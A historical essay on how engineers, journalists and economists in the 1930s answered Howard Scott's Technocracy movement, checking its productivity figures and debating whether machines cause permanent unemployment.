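# How economists, engineers and journalists answered Howard Scott's Technocracy in the 1930s

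## What Scott's Technocracy claimed in 1932 and 1933

Technocracy was a doctrine and a movement in the United States and Canada. Its leader, Howard Scott (1890–1970), taught that engineers should run production and that energy accounting should replace money prices. The movement became a national sensation in the winter of 1932–33, near the bottom of the Great Depression, when some 12 to 14 million Americans were out of work. Scott's group told them that machines had permanently eliminated many of their jobs and that the existing economic system could not survive the change. The group cited startling production figures, which newspapers reprinted widely and critics soon challenged.

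The underlying question was what kind of unemployment the country had. Cyclical unemployment comes from a general slump in business and ends when trade recovers. Technological unemployment arises when labour-saving methods displace workers faster than they find new work, and it may outlast the slump. Economists were already arguing about it in the late 1920s, so the fear of it did not originate with Scott. How long technological unemployment lasts depends on reabsorption, the re-employment of displaced workers in their old industry or another. The usual measure of the effect of machines is labour productivity, meaning output per worker or per hour worked.

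### Scott, Veblen and the Energy Survey

Scott presented himself as an engineer of wide experience, but Time magazine could confirm little of this in its profile of 26 December 1932. It traced him to a cement-pouring gang at the wartime nitrates project in Muscle Shoals, then to a small paint and floor-polish business in New Jersey, and to ten years as a talker in New York's Greenwich Village.

Around 1920 Scott led the Technical Alliance, a small circle of engineers, architects and economists whose prospectus listed the economist Thorstein Veblen as a member. Adair's *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (1970) describes the Alliance as the forerunner of the later movement. The Technocrats took the term "price system" from Veblen and used it for an economy that makes and distributes goods through money prices, profit and debt. They later insisted that the term was their own, but Adair found it in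 Veblen's early work. They also took Veblen's contrast between technicians, who know how to run industry, and owners, who hold output down to keep prices profitable. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), Veblen had imagined a "soviet of technicians" taking over, but only after a long campaign of publicity and inquiry, and Scott's survey was meant as that inquiry.

The Alliance collapsed in 1921, after Scott declined to hand over its account books. He got a second chance when Walter Rautenstrauch, head of industrial engineering at Columbia University, gave him a room there, in April 1930 according to Adair. The project became the Energy Survey of North America. In 1932, Time's *Science* pages described a plan to chart each of 3,000 commodities, from steel to corn, showing the energy used each year since 1830, the men employed, their hours and the volume produced. A relief committee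 for architects had earmarked $100,000, and two dozen otherwise idle architects were doing the work. They had finished about 150 charts when the group first sought publicity. By December, according to Time, charts of about 50 industries were ready for display, and there was talk of 300 more that were too significant to reveal.

### The argument, step by step

In "Technocracy Speaks", an article of December 1932 that appears in Technocracy Inc.'s *The Words and Wisdom of Howard Scott*, Scott treated a man as an engine of about one-tenth of a horsepower. A modern turbine of 300,000 horsepower works at three million times that rate, and since it runs for three shifts a day and a man for one, Scott credited it with the output of nine million men. Americans consumed at most 2,000 kilogram calories of energy per head per day in 1800 and more than 150,000 by 1929. Scott defined social change as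 a change in this quantity, so by his definition there had been little social change before the steam engine.

*Introduction to Technocracy* (Ackerman, Ward and colleagues, 1933), the group's authorised book, described a life cycle common to all major industries. Employment grows as an industry expands, but mechanisation reduces the hours of work needed per unit of output and eventually eliminates jobs faster than expansion creates them. Employment then falls even though output keeps rising. Their example was the car industry, which made 4.2 million cars with 241,356 workers in 1923 and 5.6 million with 226,116 in 1929. The railways employed 2.16 million men in 1920 and 1.52 million in 1930, although they carried 6.3 per cent more freight in 1929 than in 1920. The Technocrats dated the national peak of employment to 1918 and the peak of production to 1929.

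None of this makes unemployment permanent if the men who leave one industry find work in another. Economists' standard reason to expect this was the compensation argument, which holds that lower costs raise spending or investment elsewhere and so create jobs that offset those lost to machines. Ackerman and colleagues accepted that something of the kind had happened after 1850, when workers built machinery with hand tools and every new industry needed great numbers of men to equip it. But they argued that reabsorption had since stopped, because the machine-tool trades had mechanised too and a new industry now hired heavily only in its formative years. The rest of the case depends on this step, but the book supported it with a paragraph of assertion, whereas it gave columns of numbers for the earlier steps.

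Scott's article has little about wages. *The Technocrats Magazine* (1933), a popularisation published by Graphic Arts Corporation in Minneapolis, gives the plainest account of Technocracy's argument about buying power. It describes a manufacturer who borrows to build his plant and must sell more and more to pay the interest. When markets tighten, he cuts costs with better machines and fewer men. The men dismissed from his factory and every other can no longer buy what the machines make. Sales fall, he defaults, his bank fails, and its depositors stop buying as well.

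Debt interested Scott most. He wrote that physical wealth is energy converted into goods and services and then used up, so a person is wealthy by wearing out a car rather than by owning it. Under the price system, he argued, wealth consists of claims, and each claim is somebody's debt. He put total debt in the United States at more than $218 billion. In an earlier interview with Time's *Science* writers, he had said it was $200 billion and that claims against the country's productive machinery had doubled since 1912. The Minneapolis magazine illustrated the problem with a locomotive that would be obsolete in ten or twelve years, while the bonds that paid for it drew interest for eighty.

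Scott argued that output per man rises without limit while the number of paid workers shrinks and the debts stay. He concluded that each depression would be worse than the last until the price system broke down. He sketched a replacement economy in which people would receive certificates for a share of the energy converted. Each certificate would be valid only for a fixed period, which ruled out lending and accumulating debt. Yet in the same article he maintained that "Technocracy proposes no solution".

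### The figures

The numbers that made Technocracy famous reached the public through several intermediaries. Wayne W. Parrish, a journalist who identified himself with the movement, published two articles in the magazine *New Outlook* in November and December 1932. New Zealand's *Manawatu Times* summarised one of them on 30 January 1933 under the heading *Machine-Ridden*. Critics relayed the comparison between ancient and modern flour millers. The British socialist Edgar Hardcastle quoted the Athenian half, and Jones (2003) gives the modern half in *Denouement*, a short history of the movement's decline.

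| Measure | Old method | Modern method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour per man per day | 1.5 barrels (ancient Athens) | 30,000 barrels (Minneapolis) | Hardcastle; Jones |
| Pig iron per man per year | 25 tons (a century earlier) | 4,000 tons | Ackerman and colleagues; *Machine-Ridden* |
| Man-hours per car | 1,291 (1904) | 92 (1929) | Time |
| Men needed to cultivate the soil for the 1929 wheat crop | 6 million (methods of 1830) | 4,000 (best equipment) | Time |
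| Bricks per man per day | 450 | 400,000 | Ackerman and colleagues; *Machine-Ridden* |

The Technocrats also claimed that one hundred men, working steadily in fewer than a dozen plants, could make all the bricks the United States needed. They said that a new machine for making light bulbs replaced 10,000 men, and that a plant in Milwaukee turned out 10,000 car frames a day with 208 men.

Such figures mostly cover direct labour, the work done in the plant itself, rather than the indirect labour of building its machines and supplying its fuel, materials and transport. For example, the car industry employment figures in *Introduction to Technocracy* leave out workers in the factories that made bodies and accessories.

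The same claim could also change from one printing to the next. *Time*'s first report had the light-bulb machine making 540 bulbs a minute and its December profile had it making 442, but in both it replaced 10,000 men. In the *New Outlook* version, the modern brickworks produced 400,000 bricks a day per man. In the authorised book, twenty men on the machine produced 300,000 a day, or 15,000 each. The figure for pig iron rose from 4,000 tons per man to 10,000 in the book, which had thirty men producing 300,000 tons a year.

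### Forecasts and promises

*Time* reported the Technocrats as saying that if every American factory returned to its 1929 level of production, half of the 12 to 14 million people then out of work would still be unemployed. This is the clearest statement of what the group meant by permanent unemployment. The *New York Times* of 6 August 1932, as Adair quotes it, carried a more general forecast from the Columbia group that unemployment would keep rising to a maximum under the present system, which would then collapse.

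Scott was careful about dates. In July 1933 he told teachers in Chicago that he put unemployment at 15 million, and said only that it would reach 20 million before long if the trend continued. Popularisers were less cautious. *The Technocrats Magazine* said that 30 million might be out of work in 1933, and the choice on its cover was between 30 million unemployed and an income of $20,000 a year for every family.

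The forecast also promised leisure. If machines could do nearly everything, the remaining work, shared equally, would take very little time. Time's first report put it at 660 hours a year for each worker. Its December profile put it at about 12½ hours a week for twenty years of a person's life, which is nearly the same annual total. The Spectator's *Technocracy* (1933) told British readers on 6 January that North America could meet all its needs with a four-day week of four-hour days. That schedule equals 660 hours a year only if people work about 41 weeks. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* credits the promise of this schedule to a book by Harold Loeb, a writer who became one of the movement's chief promoters.

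### Scott and his interpreters

Not all of these claims can be attributed to Scott, who published little. In January 1933 he boasted that the group had written 14,000 words in all, "the most potent 14,000 words" to date. Other writers published far more. Adair quotes the journalist Bruce Bliven, who complained that books on Technocracy were coming out at the rate of one a day, nearly all of them with a repudiation from Scott attached. The $20,000 income and the 30 million jobless come from this secondary literature.

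Parrish's claims are harder to attribute. His article and Ackerman's chapter both compare the ore from Minnesota's Mesabi Range with the pyramid of Khufu, in almost the same words (Parrish had the miners exceeding the pyramid's tonnage in four weeks, Ackerman in six). One may have copied the other, but it seems more likely that both used the group's own material. The claims about pig iron and bricks were therefore Technocracy's in substance, even where Parrish's numbers differ from those the group later authorised.

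Scott and Rautenstrauch took no position on what should follow from the figures. In December they told a reporter, whose dispatch the *Auckland Star* printed under the title *Technocracy*, that they ran a "fact laboratory". They said that it was not their purpose to propose a remedy and that they had not yet gathered all the facts on which conclusions must rest, which was hard to reconcile with their forecast of collapse.

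### From June 1932 to January 1933

Scott first presented the survey's findings in public on 15 June 1932, to a meeting of the American Statistical Association in New York. The *New York Times* published a longer report on the project on 6 August. Parrish's articles followed in the autumn, and in December the subject suddenly spread through the news pages, sermons and radio comedy. The January issue of *Harper's* carried a major article, prepared under Scott's supervision, declaring the failure of the price system inescapable. A shop in Monrovia, California, advertised a "Pre-Technocracy Clearance Sale", according to *Time*'s Science pages.

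On 13 January 1933 Scott addressed 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists at the Hotel Pierre in New York, in a speech broadcast nationwide by radio. He had a chance to answer his critics and say what he wanted done, but he spoke haltingly, told the audience that Technocracy had "no theory of the assumption of power", and refused to answer questions afterwards. Charles Bonner, later a leader of one branch of the movement, remembered the evening as its crisis, mainly because Scott spoke so badly.

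Within the week, on 18 January, Columbia's president, Nicholas Murray Butler, denied any academic connection between the university and Technocracy; Columbia had only lent the group space. Six days later the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Rautenstrauch, Ackerman and two other leading members had resigned because they objected to some of Scott's statements. The research would continue at Columbia without Scott, on what the university called a scholarly basis. Scott accepted the resignations, appealed to the public for money, and in March founded Technocracy Inc. to carry on under his own direction.

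## The case that the figures were wrong

From December 1932, engineers, journalists and at least one socialist attacked Technocracy's figures. Some checked the arithmetic, while others looked into Howard Scott's past. Newspapers often ran both kinds of attack together, but only checking the figures could show whether machines had raised output as much as Scott's group claimed.

### Iron, flour and bricks

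The best-known check came from John H. Van Deventer, editor of the trade journal *Iron Age*. According to *Denouement*, he found that output per worker in the iron industry had risen 23-fold in fifty years, not 650-fold as Scott had claimed. For flour, the corrected figure was 500 barrels per man per day, against the Technocrats' 30,000. A 23-fold gain in fifty years is still enormous, about 6.5 per cent a year compounded, but a 650-fold gain would require almost 14 per cent. Scott's figure is also hard to reconcile with the group's better-known claims about pig iron, which imply a 160-fold gain (from 25 tons per man to 4,000) or a 400-fold gain (from 25 to 10,000), both over a century.

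Jones gives Van Deventer's results but not his calculations. Flour is the easier claim to test, because the Technocrats published most of the numbers needed. Ackerman and colleagues reported that American mills ground 546 million bushels of wheat in 1929 with 27,000 wage earners. It takes about 4.6 bushels to make a barrel of flour, so the mills produced roughly 119 million barrels, or about 4,400 per worker over the year and fifteen per working day. If one man had produced 30,000 barrels a day, thirteen men could have milled all the country's flour. Even 500 barrels is far above the average, and presumably describes a very efficient mill or only the men who tended the rollers. Wheat ground per worker, calculated from the same totals, rose by 38 per cent between 1899 and 1929, or about 1.1 per cent a year.

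The authorised book came out on 20 January 1933. According to Adair, the *New York Times* said it qualified and explained earlier overstatements. The corrections were uneven. The book cut the brick figure by 96 per cent. If the claim that a hundred men could make all the nation's bricks assumed the old rate, the new rate would require nearly 2,700. The book also replaced the Minneapolis miller with industry totals, but it raised the figure for pig iron.

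*Time*'s two reports gave different speeds for the light-bulb machine that supposedly replaced 10,000 men. According to the authorised book, it made 650,000 globes a day, or about 450 a minute if it never stopped, and raised output per man 550-fold. Replacing 10,000 men at that rate would take a crew of about eighteen, which the machine may have had. But a globe is only the glass part of a lamp, so the comparison leaves out everyone who fitted the filaments and bases.

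Some errors were slips. Time's *Technocrats*, the magazine's first report on the group, said that making 11 million tons of steel in 1900 took 600 million man-hours, and put this at 70 hours a ton when it should be 55. Somebody probably mixed up two years, because dividing the 770 million hours for 1929 by the 1900 tonnage gives 70. With the correct figure, output per hour still rose about fourfold by 1929, instead of more than fivefold.

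Critics could also be careless. *Technocracy Claims*, a New Zealand newspaper report, contrasted a 75-fold gain in a workman's efficiency with the 9,000-fold gain it attributed to the Technocrats. The nearest figure in the authorised book is nine million, and it compares a power-station turbine with a human body.

### The labour that the comparisons left out

Hardcastle, writing in the *Socialist Standard* in February 1933, objected more to what the Technocrats had counted than to their arithmetic. Their comparisons covered only direct labour. This exaggerates the gain, because mechanisation moves work from the mill to the people who build its machines and keep it supplied.

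Suppose a batch of flour once took 100 hours of milling and 20 hours of other work, and a modern mill cuts the milling to one hour but leaves the other work at 20. Output per hour of direct labour has risen a hundredfold. Counting all the labour, 120 hours have become 21, a gain of less than sixfold. Nobody could correct for the other work in real industries in 1933. Hardcastle noted that a United States government committee on technological unemployment had just reported that the information did not exist for separate trades.

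Totals for all factories go some way round the difficulty, since the people who build machines are factory workers too, though miners and railwaymen are not. Hardcastle found such totals among the Technocrats' own figures. Between 1920 and 1929 the number of workers in American factories fell by 6 per cent while output rose by 36 per cent. Output per worker therefore changed by a factor of

1.36 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 1.45

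That is a rise of about 45 per cent in nine years, or 4.2 per cent a year compounded. Hardcastle wrote "nearly 7 per cent", which is too high; even dividing 45 by nine gives only 5. The mistake weakened his own argument that productivity grew slowly. In a second article in the same paper, Hardcastle (1934) cited about 5 per cent a year for American factories.

Hardcastle used the totals to dispute Wayne Parrish's claim that man-hours per unit of product had dropped "to levels approaching zero". If that were true of industry as a whole, he replied, nearly everyone would be out of work, yet the Technocrats themselves put American unemployment at no more than 20 per cent.

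The showpiece figures also misled because they described the best plant in an industry, which can be decades ahead of the average. Hardcastle attributed the lag to the cost of new equipment, the cost of training people to use it, and the private ownership of patents. Old and new methods were therefore used side by side for years. He pointed out that electric lighting had been commercially viable for half a century, yet electricity was only then becoming the main source of light and power.

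His 1934 article tried this on British statistics. Monetary reformers had held up boot-making as a trade that machines had transformed, but output per worker rose from 22 pairs a week in 1924 to 26 in 1930, less than 3 per cent a year. One engineer had told radio listeners and readers of astounding gains, including a seventyfold rise in a wheatfield worker's daily output, but employment in British agriculture had fallen by about 7.5 per cent in ten years. The British averages make it hard to believe that machines were emptying whole trades of workers within a few years, though they cannot refute a claim about one mill in Minneapolis, and British industry differed from American industry.

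### The engineers

Technocracy proposed that engineers should run the economy, so engineers' opinion of it mattered more than most. In January 1933 the American Engineering Council, which represented the profession's societies, called it the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated", as quoted in Time's *Technocracy's Week*. According to Jones, the council charged Technocracy with unprofessional activity, questionable data and unwarranted conclusions. Science News had reported the council's verdict by 28 January in *Organized Engineers Repudiate Technocracy* (1933). Scott had said on the evening of his Hotel Pierre speech, "We do not have to answer our critics. Time will tell."

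Individual engineers were less united. Professors at Ohio State University had withdrawn their names as sponsors when Scott came to lecture there, but the Ohio State Engineer's *What They Say About Technocracy* (1933) collected very mixed opinions from seven members of the university's engineering college. The dean, E. A. Hitchcock, conceded that Technocracy might contain "some small truths" and said that an engineer should have nothing to do with extravagant claims. J. C. Prior, a civil engineer, thought his profession could help repair the machinery of government but doubted that it would do so through Technocracy.

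Two of the seven could compare what they had heard with their own fields. A. S. Watts, who chaired ceramic engineering, agreed that automatic machinery was displacing a considerable number of unskilled brickworkers. He saw little evidence that it would much affect skilled ones, and he expected plants to need more technically trained men, because too many factors affect the process for a machine to guarantee a uniform product. James Withrow of chemical engineering had heard Scott talk for about five minutes. Scott took his examples from chemical engineering, and Withrow judged every one of them probably wrong. But he told readers that this was no basis for condemning Scott's ideas, and he scolded Columbia for lacking the courage to stand by the research.

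Three others defended the idea behind the publicity. E. E. Dreese, an electrical engineer, thought it neither new nor startling that a government should apply engineering methods to a civilisation that depended on machines. C. A. Norman of mechanical engineering wrote that an "economic set-up" kept engineers from producing and distributing all that they could. H. E. Nold, a mining engineer, came closest to Scott. He wrote that more automatic machinery meant fewer hours of labour per unit, and that the process, if it continued indefinitely, would end in factories without wage earners, with a danger point somewhere along the way. Nold also called most of the noise about Technocracy "pure bunk". None of the three defended a particular figure.

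### The press and Scott's past

Some of the loudest criticism had no figures in it. In December 1932 the statistician and business analyst Roger Babson called Technocracy "bunk and nonsense" and accused it of wanting to cure unemployment by restricting production. Walter Rautenstrauch, Scott's host at Columbia, replied in the dispatch that the *Auckland Star* printed. He said that Babson had not informed himself about the data, that he had never received an authoritative statement of the findings, and that the group had never suggested limiting production. He was right on the last point, since Technocracy's complaint was that owners held production down. The second point was awkward for his own side, because the authorised book was still five weeks away and critics had to work largely from what journalists had printed. Rautenstrauch then brought up Babson's own cheerful statements from the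 boom years, which had ended up in a little book called *Oh, Yeah?*

The columnist Walter Lippmann regarded the excitement over Technocracy as part of the pathology of the depression. Bowen (1933), in *Hanover Browsing*, a column in Dartmouth College's alumni magazine, thought that Lippmann might be right about this but had made his task too easy by taking statements out of context and removing their qualifying clauses, which turned them into absolutes. The qualifications mattered. Ackerman and colleagues wrote that man-hours per unit were approaching zero "in all our best practices", and the claim is absurd without those words. But Parrish, a supporter, had published it without them.

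The *New York Herald Tribune* published an inquiry into Scott's past and an editorial, which *Time* found rather lofty, assuring Wall Street that the existing order was in no danger. *Time*'s own profile reported that former associates had wrongly believed Scott held a doctorate from the technical university at Charlottenburg in Germany. It also reported that he had persuaded the chief engineer at Muscle Shoals that he could build an efficient carbide furnace, and that the company dropped him after months without a result. Guido Marx had doubted Scott years earlier. Thorstein Veblen had invited Marx from California to lecture in New York around 1919, and Marx met Scott there. Scott used technical terms so inaccurately that Marx could not believe he was a trained technician. According to American Heritage, the historian William Akin later found little sign that Scott had any formal education.

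All of this mattered in deciding how far to trust figures that nobody outside the group could inspect, though it doesn't make the pig-iron figure wrong. Most of the promised charts were unfinished or withheld, so readers relied heavily on the word of the man in charge.

The journalist Allen Raymond combined both lines of attack in *What Is Technocracy?* (1933). A reviewer in the Virginia Quarterly Review called the book "objective but reportorial" and said much of it was interviews and paraphrase. Raymond concluded that the figures were "wildly inaccurate" and the research "worthless", and Hardcastle reported with satisfaction that *The Economist* agreed.

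Newspaper opinion was also running against Technocracy. Adair reprints a count by Henry Elsner, who studied the movement, of articles that took sides between 25 December and 28 January. The *New York Times* carried 18 for Technocracy and 38 against, and the *Detroit News* 6 for and 19 against. In the *Times*, hostile articles led by 8 to 6 in the week of the Hotel Pierre speech and by 11 to 3 the week after, which fits the usual account that the speech turned the press against Technocracy. The *Detroit News* does not fit that account, because 17 of its 19 hostile articles had appeared by 14 January, the day after Scott spoke.

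### What survives the corrections

Bowen made the fairest attempt to find out which of the Technocrats' claims were sound. He compared their statements with the report on recent social trends by a committee President Hoover had appointed, and with other sources. He found no significant evidence that the trends Scott described were unreal, but he would have discounted many of the more spectacular figures by 50 per cent or more.

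That discount is far too small for the most striking claims. The flour figure must be cut by 98 per cent to reach 500 barrels, and the iron figure by 96 per cent to reach Van Deventer's 23-fold. But some of the industry totals may need no discount at all. The authorised book's figures for the car industry imply that output per worker rose by 44 per cent between 1923 and 1929. The book also reports that man-hours per car fell from 133 to 92 over the same years, which implies a similar rise of 45 per cent in output per hour. Raymond's "worthless" is too strong for research that included figures like these. Temple (1944), a later critic on the left, similarly found the charts of productive capacity and of the displacement of labour useful, but said the trends were already well known.

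The corrected figures also change the estimated size of the unemployment problem. In American factories overall, output grew by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1920 to 1929 and output per worker by 4.2 per cent, so employment shrank by about 0.7 per cent a year. This displacement of workers was real, but it came from a small difference between two moderate growth rates, and slightly faster growth in sales would have eliminated it.

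The checks on iron and flour could not settle whether the people who lost factory jobs found others. The economist Virgil Jordan tried to answer that question from the census, in figures that appeared in the Dominion's *Soundness Doubted* (1933). Manufacturing employed 102 of every 1,000 Americans in 1920 and 95 in 1930. At the 1930 population, that drop comes to about 850,000 people, and Jordan calculated that other occupations had taken on all of them and 500,000 more. But the census recorded people's usual occupations whether or not they had work, so a man listed as a salesman or a driver in 1930 may still have been looking for a job.

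## The case against permanent unemployment

The compensation argument gave economists a theoretical reason to expect what Jordan claimed to find in the census. It holds that money saved by machines creates work elsewhere. If that is right, displaced workers eventually find other jobs even when productivity rises very fast, so the argument does not depend on how many barrels of flour one man could mill in a day.

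Dankert (1933), in *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, gave a clear version of the case against permanent unemployment two months after Scott's speech at the Hotel Pierre. Clyde Dankert, who taught economics at Dartmouth College, adapted the article from a talk to a faculty club. An editorial note, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Facts and Fallacies*, said that he did not mean to discuss the fine points of Technocracy. He was more interested in the widespread belief that machines were using up the supply of work.

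### The fixed work-fund and Say's law

Economists used the term "fixed work-fund" for the belief that there is only so much work to be done, so that people lose every task a machine takes over. Dankert found this belief well outside Scott's circle, including in a claim by Walter Teagle, president of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, who was leading a campaign to share work among more people. Teagle had said that if the twelve-hour day of the 1880s had still been in force in 1928, 40 per cent of workmen would have had no jobs. Dankert asked whether a sixteen-hour day would have put 80 per cent out of work, and a twenty-hour day 99.8 per cent. He thought longer hours would mainly have given Americans a much higher material standard of living.

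The same reasoning applied to the short working week the Technocrats promised. Dankert expected hours to fall considerably, but he saw no reason to think this would cure unemployment, which could be as bad with a four-hour day as with an eight-hour one. He accepted work-sharing only as temporary relief.

Dankert based his case against the fixed work-fund on Say's law, named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say. A farmer who brings extra wheat to a barter market wants something else in return. His extra supply is also extra demand, so there cannot be too much of everything at once. Dankert added that in an economy with money and credit the law holds only in the long run, and that producers can still make more than they can sell at the prices they want. Both qualifications applied in 1933, so an unemployed man could not tell from the law how long he would have to wait for work.

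### From a cheaper product to new jobs

Dankert traced where the money saved by a machine might go. If the producer cuts his price, buyers take more of the product, and the number of jobs lost depends on the elasticity of demand. If demand is very elastic, the plant may even need more workers. If the producer keeps his price up, his profits rise, and he can spend them, invest them or leave them in a bank, which can lend them out. Dankert admitted that in 1933 banks had plenty to lend but businessmen were too unsure of the future to borrow.

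An invented plant shows how much the argument asks of demand. It employs 100 workers at $5 a day and makes 1,000 units a day, which sell at $2 each. Wages therefore account for 50 cents of the price. A new machine halves the labour needed per unit, and the owner passes the whole saving on, so the price falls to $1.75. (The example ignores the cost of the machine.)

| Units sold per day at $1.75 | Workers needed | Buyers' spending per day |
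|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | $1,750 |
| 1,143 | 57 | $2,000 |
| 2,000 | 100 | $3,500 |

In the middle row, buyers spend the same amount on the product as before, but 43 people lose their jobs. The $214 a day that the plant no longer pays them now pays for materials, fuel and the other costs of making 143 more units. To keep all 100 workers, the plant would have to double its sales after a price cut of one-eighth. Few products have demand that elastic, so most of the new jobs would have to come from other industries.

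The top row shows a harder problem. Sales stay at 1,000, so buyers save $250 a day and can spend it on other things. But the 50 dismissed workers have lost $250 a day in wages. If they cut their spending on other industries' goods by the full amount, those industries sell no more than before. Buying power has only moved from one group to another, and no employer has a reason to hire 50 more people.

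Dankert granted that this objection had a little merit, but he gave three reasons why the loss of buying power would be smaller than it seemed. Some of the dismissed workers would draw on savings that they would not otherwise have touched. Others would buy on credit. And because producers usually hire before they sell their goods, some of the displaced would be earning again before those sales took place. If savings and credit let the 50 workers go on spending $100 a day, other industries would sell $100 a day more than before the machine arrived and would need more staff.

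The case against permanent unemployment is strongest in good times. Savings run out and lenders want repayment, so new jobs have to appear fairly soon, but firms hire ahead of sales only when they expect to sell. Dankert conceded that how displaced workers find new jobs was "incompletely understood" by economists.

### Impossible, or only unlikely?

Other economists were more certain. In *The Problem of Unemployment* (1931), Paul Douglas and Aaron Director wrote that "permanent technological unemployment is impossible", though they expected "a considerable intervening period of unemployment" first. Lewis Corey, a Marxist, quoted both statements in *The Decline of American Capitalism* (1934) and asked why the causes of a long interval of unemployment could not combine to produce a permanent surplus of workers.

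He also disputed the starting point, writing that prices had not fallen in line with rising productivity between 1923 and 1929, so firms had kept much of the gain. In the hypothetical plant, an owner who holds the price at $2 makes an extra $250 a day in profit. If the owner deposits that money in a bank that cannot find borrowers, no other spending replaces what his former workers stop spending in other industries.

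Hans Neisser, a German-born economist, made the most careful attack on the theory in the *American Economic Review* in 1942. EconoSpeak's *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014) reprints long extracts, and Bakvis's *"Permanent" Technological Unemployment Reconsidered* (1973) explains the reasoning. Neisser showed that Douglas and Director's argument required two conditions besides steady total spending. Industries that gain customers must be able to expand output without raising prices, or higher prices will absorb some of the new spending. A dollar's worth of output must also employ the same amount of labour in every industry. The hypothetical plant breaks the second condition as soon as the machine is installed, because it goes from employing one worker for every $20 of sales to one for every $35.

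Neisser concluded that economists knew of no mechanism that in every situation "would secure the full absorption of displaced workers". He thought the standard theory of his day was better founded than Douglas and Director's argument, because it ruled out technological unemployment only in a complete long-run equilibrium, after every firm had adjusted its size and equipment. This was a much weaker claim than that such unemployment was impossible, and Neisser thought even this theory led to no clear answer. But he did not side with Scott, because his own preliminary research had convinced him that popular opinion vastly exaggerated how much unemployment machines had caused.

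Neisser complained that most American textbooks avoided technological unemployment. Küsters and Schneider (2025) found in *What is technological unemployment* that textbooks still leave it out, and that most definitions economists have used are brief and imprecise.

### Could the economy still adjust?

Edward Mason, an associate professor of economics at Harvard, dismissed the Technocrats as faddists but took technological unemployment seriously. In January 1933 he gave an interview to the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, which printed it as *Technocracy Scored by Mason as Nation's Newest Fad for Depression Struck Americans*. Mason said the country had always reabsorbed all its labour and might do so again. But the economic system, he said, was now "far more inelastic than that of the past century", and technological unemployment was becoming more apparent every day.

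Mason did not explain what had stiffened. Alvin Hansen, another American economist, pointed to the institutions that controlled modern industry, especially those that kept wages rigid. As Jerome (1934) summarised his view in *The Effects of Mechanization*, these institutions could delay the rehiring of displaced workers and, under certain conditions, prevent it. Dankert partly agreed. He warned that employers would cut jobs if wages stayed above what workers added to the value of output, and he thought that depressions would be shorter if wages, rents and interest adjusted faster. On this view, the compensation argument applies when prices and wages can move, which made it unreliable in the 1930s.

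Hardcastle also expected recovery, but he did not expect industry to rehire all the unemployed. Scott believed that unsold goods and unemployment would pile up until the system broke. Hardcastle replied that capitalism had a "crude but adequate method" of dealing with overproduction. Owners who cannot sell at a profit dismiss their workers and shut their factories, and the weaker firms go out of business. The unsold stocks then gradually clear, and output can grow again.

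Hardcastle expected some of the displaced to find work in new industries and in distribution, partly because the rich would buy more luxuries. Public works would employ others, and the rest would live on unemployment pay, poor relief or charity. He wrote that markets do expand, "although not as much as production". He therefore rejected Scott's forecast of collapse but did not accept the economists' assurance that nearly everyone would get back to work.

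### What happened to displaced workers

Dankert also argued that if machines caused permanent unemployment, the previous century should have supplied convincing proof, and it had not. But nobody had been collecting the evidence. *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a paper in *Past & Present* on the loss of hand-spinning in Britain's industrial revolution, points out that there was no labour force survey at the time. Historians can estimate how many women spun before and after the machines came, but they cannot say exactly how many the machines left unemployed.

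Better records exist for English bootmaking, a later trade. A study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) used more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911. Mechanisation eliminated 152,000 artisan jobs, while 144,000 new jobs appeared. Established bootmakers rarely lost their jobs, and the craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. This adjustment is gentler than the one Dankert described, but it needs decades, which American workers in the 1920s did not have.

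The economist David Weintraub published the best contemporary estimates for the 1920s in December 1932, just as newspapers were covering Technocracy heavily. He separated changes in employment into the number of jobs that higher output per worker had made unnecessary and the number that changes in total output had added or removed. Jerome and Corey both reported his results for 1920 to 1929.

| Industry | Jobs lost to higher efficiency | Jobs added or lost through output | Net change |
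|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2,832,000 | +2,416,000 | −416,000 |
| Main railways | 345,000 | −71,000 | −416,000 |
| Coal mining | 95,000 | −76,000 | −171,000 |
| Total | 3,272,000 | +2,269,000 | −1,003,000 |

Growth in output made up for about 85 per cent of the factory jobs lost to efficiency. It made up for none of the jobs lost that way on the railways and in the mines, where output fell. Corey blamed technology for much of that fall too, since lorries took freight from the railways and electricity replaced coal.

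The totals depend heavily on the year the count stops. The combined loss since 1920 was 471,000 jobs by 1923, 1,458,000 by 1928 and about a million by 1929, according to Weintraub's yearly figures. His "efficiency" also included better management, the closing of poor plants and a slightly shorter working week, so machines caused only part of the displacement. Because he counted jobs rather than people, his figures do not show whether the men dismissed were the ones hired later, or how many went to work in shops, garages and other services.

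Dankert described a race in which displacement always stays ahead of reabsorption, by a distance that varies. Weintraub later estimated that reabsorption in manufacturing took about a year and a half when no recession interrupted it. Since efficiency eliminated about 315,000 factory jobs a year, a wait that long might leave roughly 470,000 people between jobs at any moment in normal times. Unemployment on that scale is serious, but it is a small fraction of the 12 to 14 million people then out of work.

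Harry Jerome of the National Bureau of Economic Research came to a similar view. He began his study in the mid-1920s, after Congress had restricted immigration and people wondered whether machines could make up for a shortage of labour (Jerome 1934, *Summary*). By the time he finished, the public feared a surplus. Jerome was not convinced that mechanisation tended to create an ever larger body of permanently unemployed people. But he accepted that faster displacement of workers probably meant a larger pool of people waiting for work, and that such a pool could last even though its members kept changing.

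The number of unemployed people seems to have grown during the boom. Wesley Mitchell, an economist whom Corey quotes, calculated early in 1929 that it had risen by more than 650,000 between 1920 and 1927. The economy therefore reabsorbed many displaced workers, but not all of them, even in prosperous years.

### Scott's forecast against the unemployment figures

Scott avoided dates, but Hardcastle reported a dated forecast from the Technocrats. The *Manchester Guardian* of 27 December 1932 reported that they expected about 25 million unemployed by 1934. The official table, *Civilian population and labor force, 1929–94*, gives 1.55 million unemployed for 1929 and 12.83 million for 1933. *Annual Estimates of Unemployment in the United States, 1900-1954* (Lebergott, 1957) puts the 1934 figure at 11.34 million, or 21.7 per cent of the labour force. Unemployment therefore fell in 1934, whereas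 the forecast required it to nearly double from its 1933 level.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first worked out these numbers in 1945, according to Lebergott's *Labor Force, Employment, and Unemployment, 1929-39*, so nobody in the 1930s could have looked them up.

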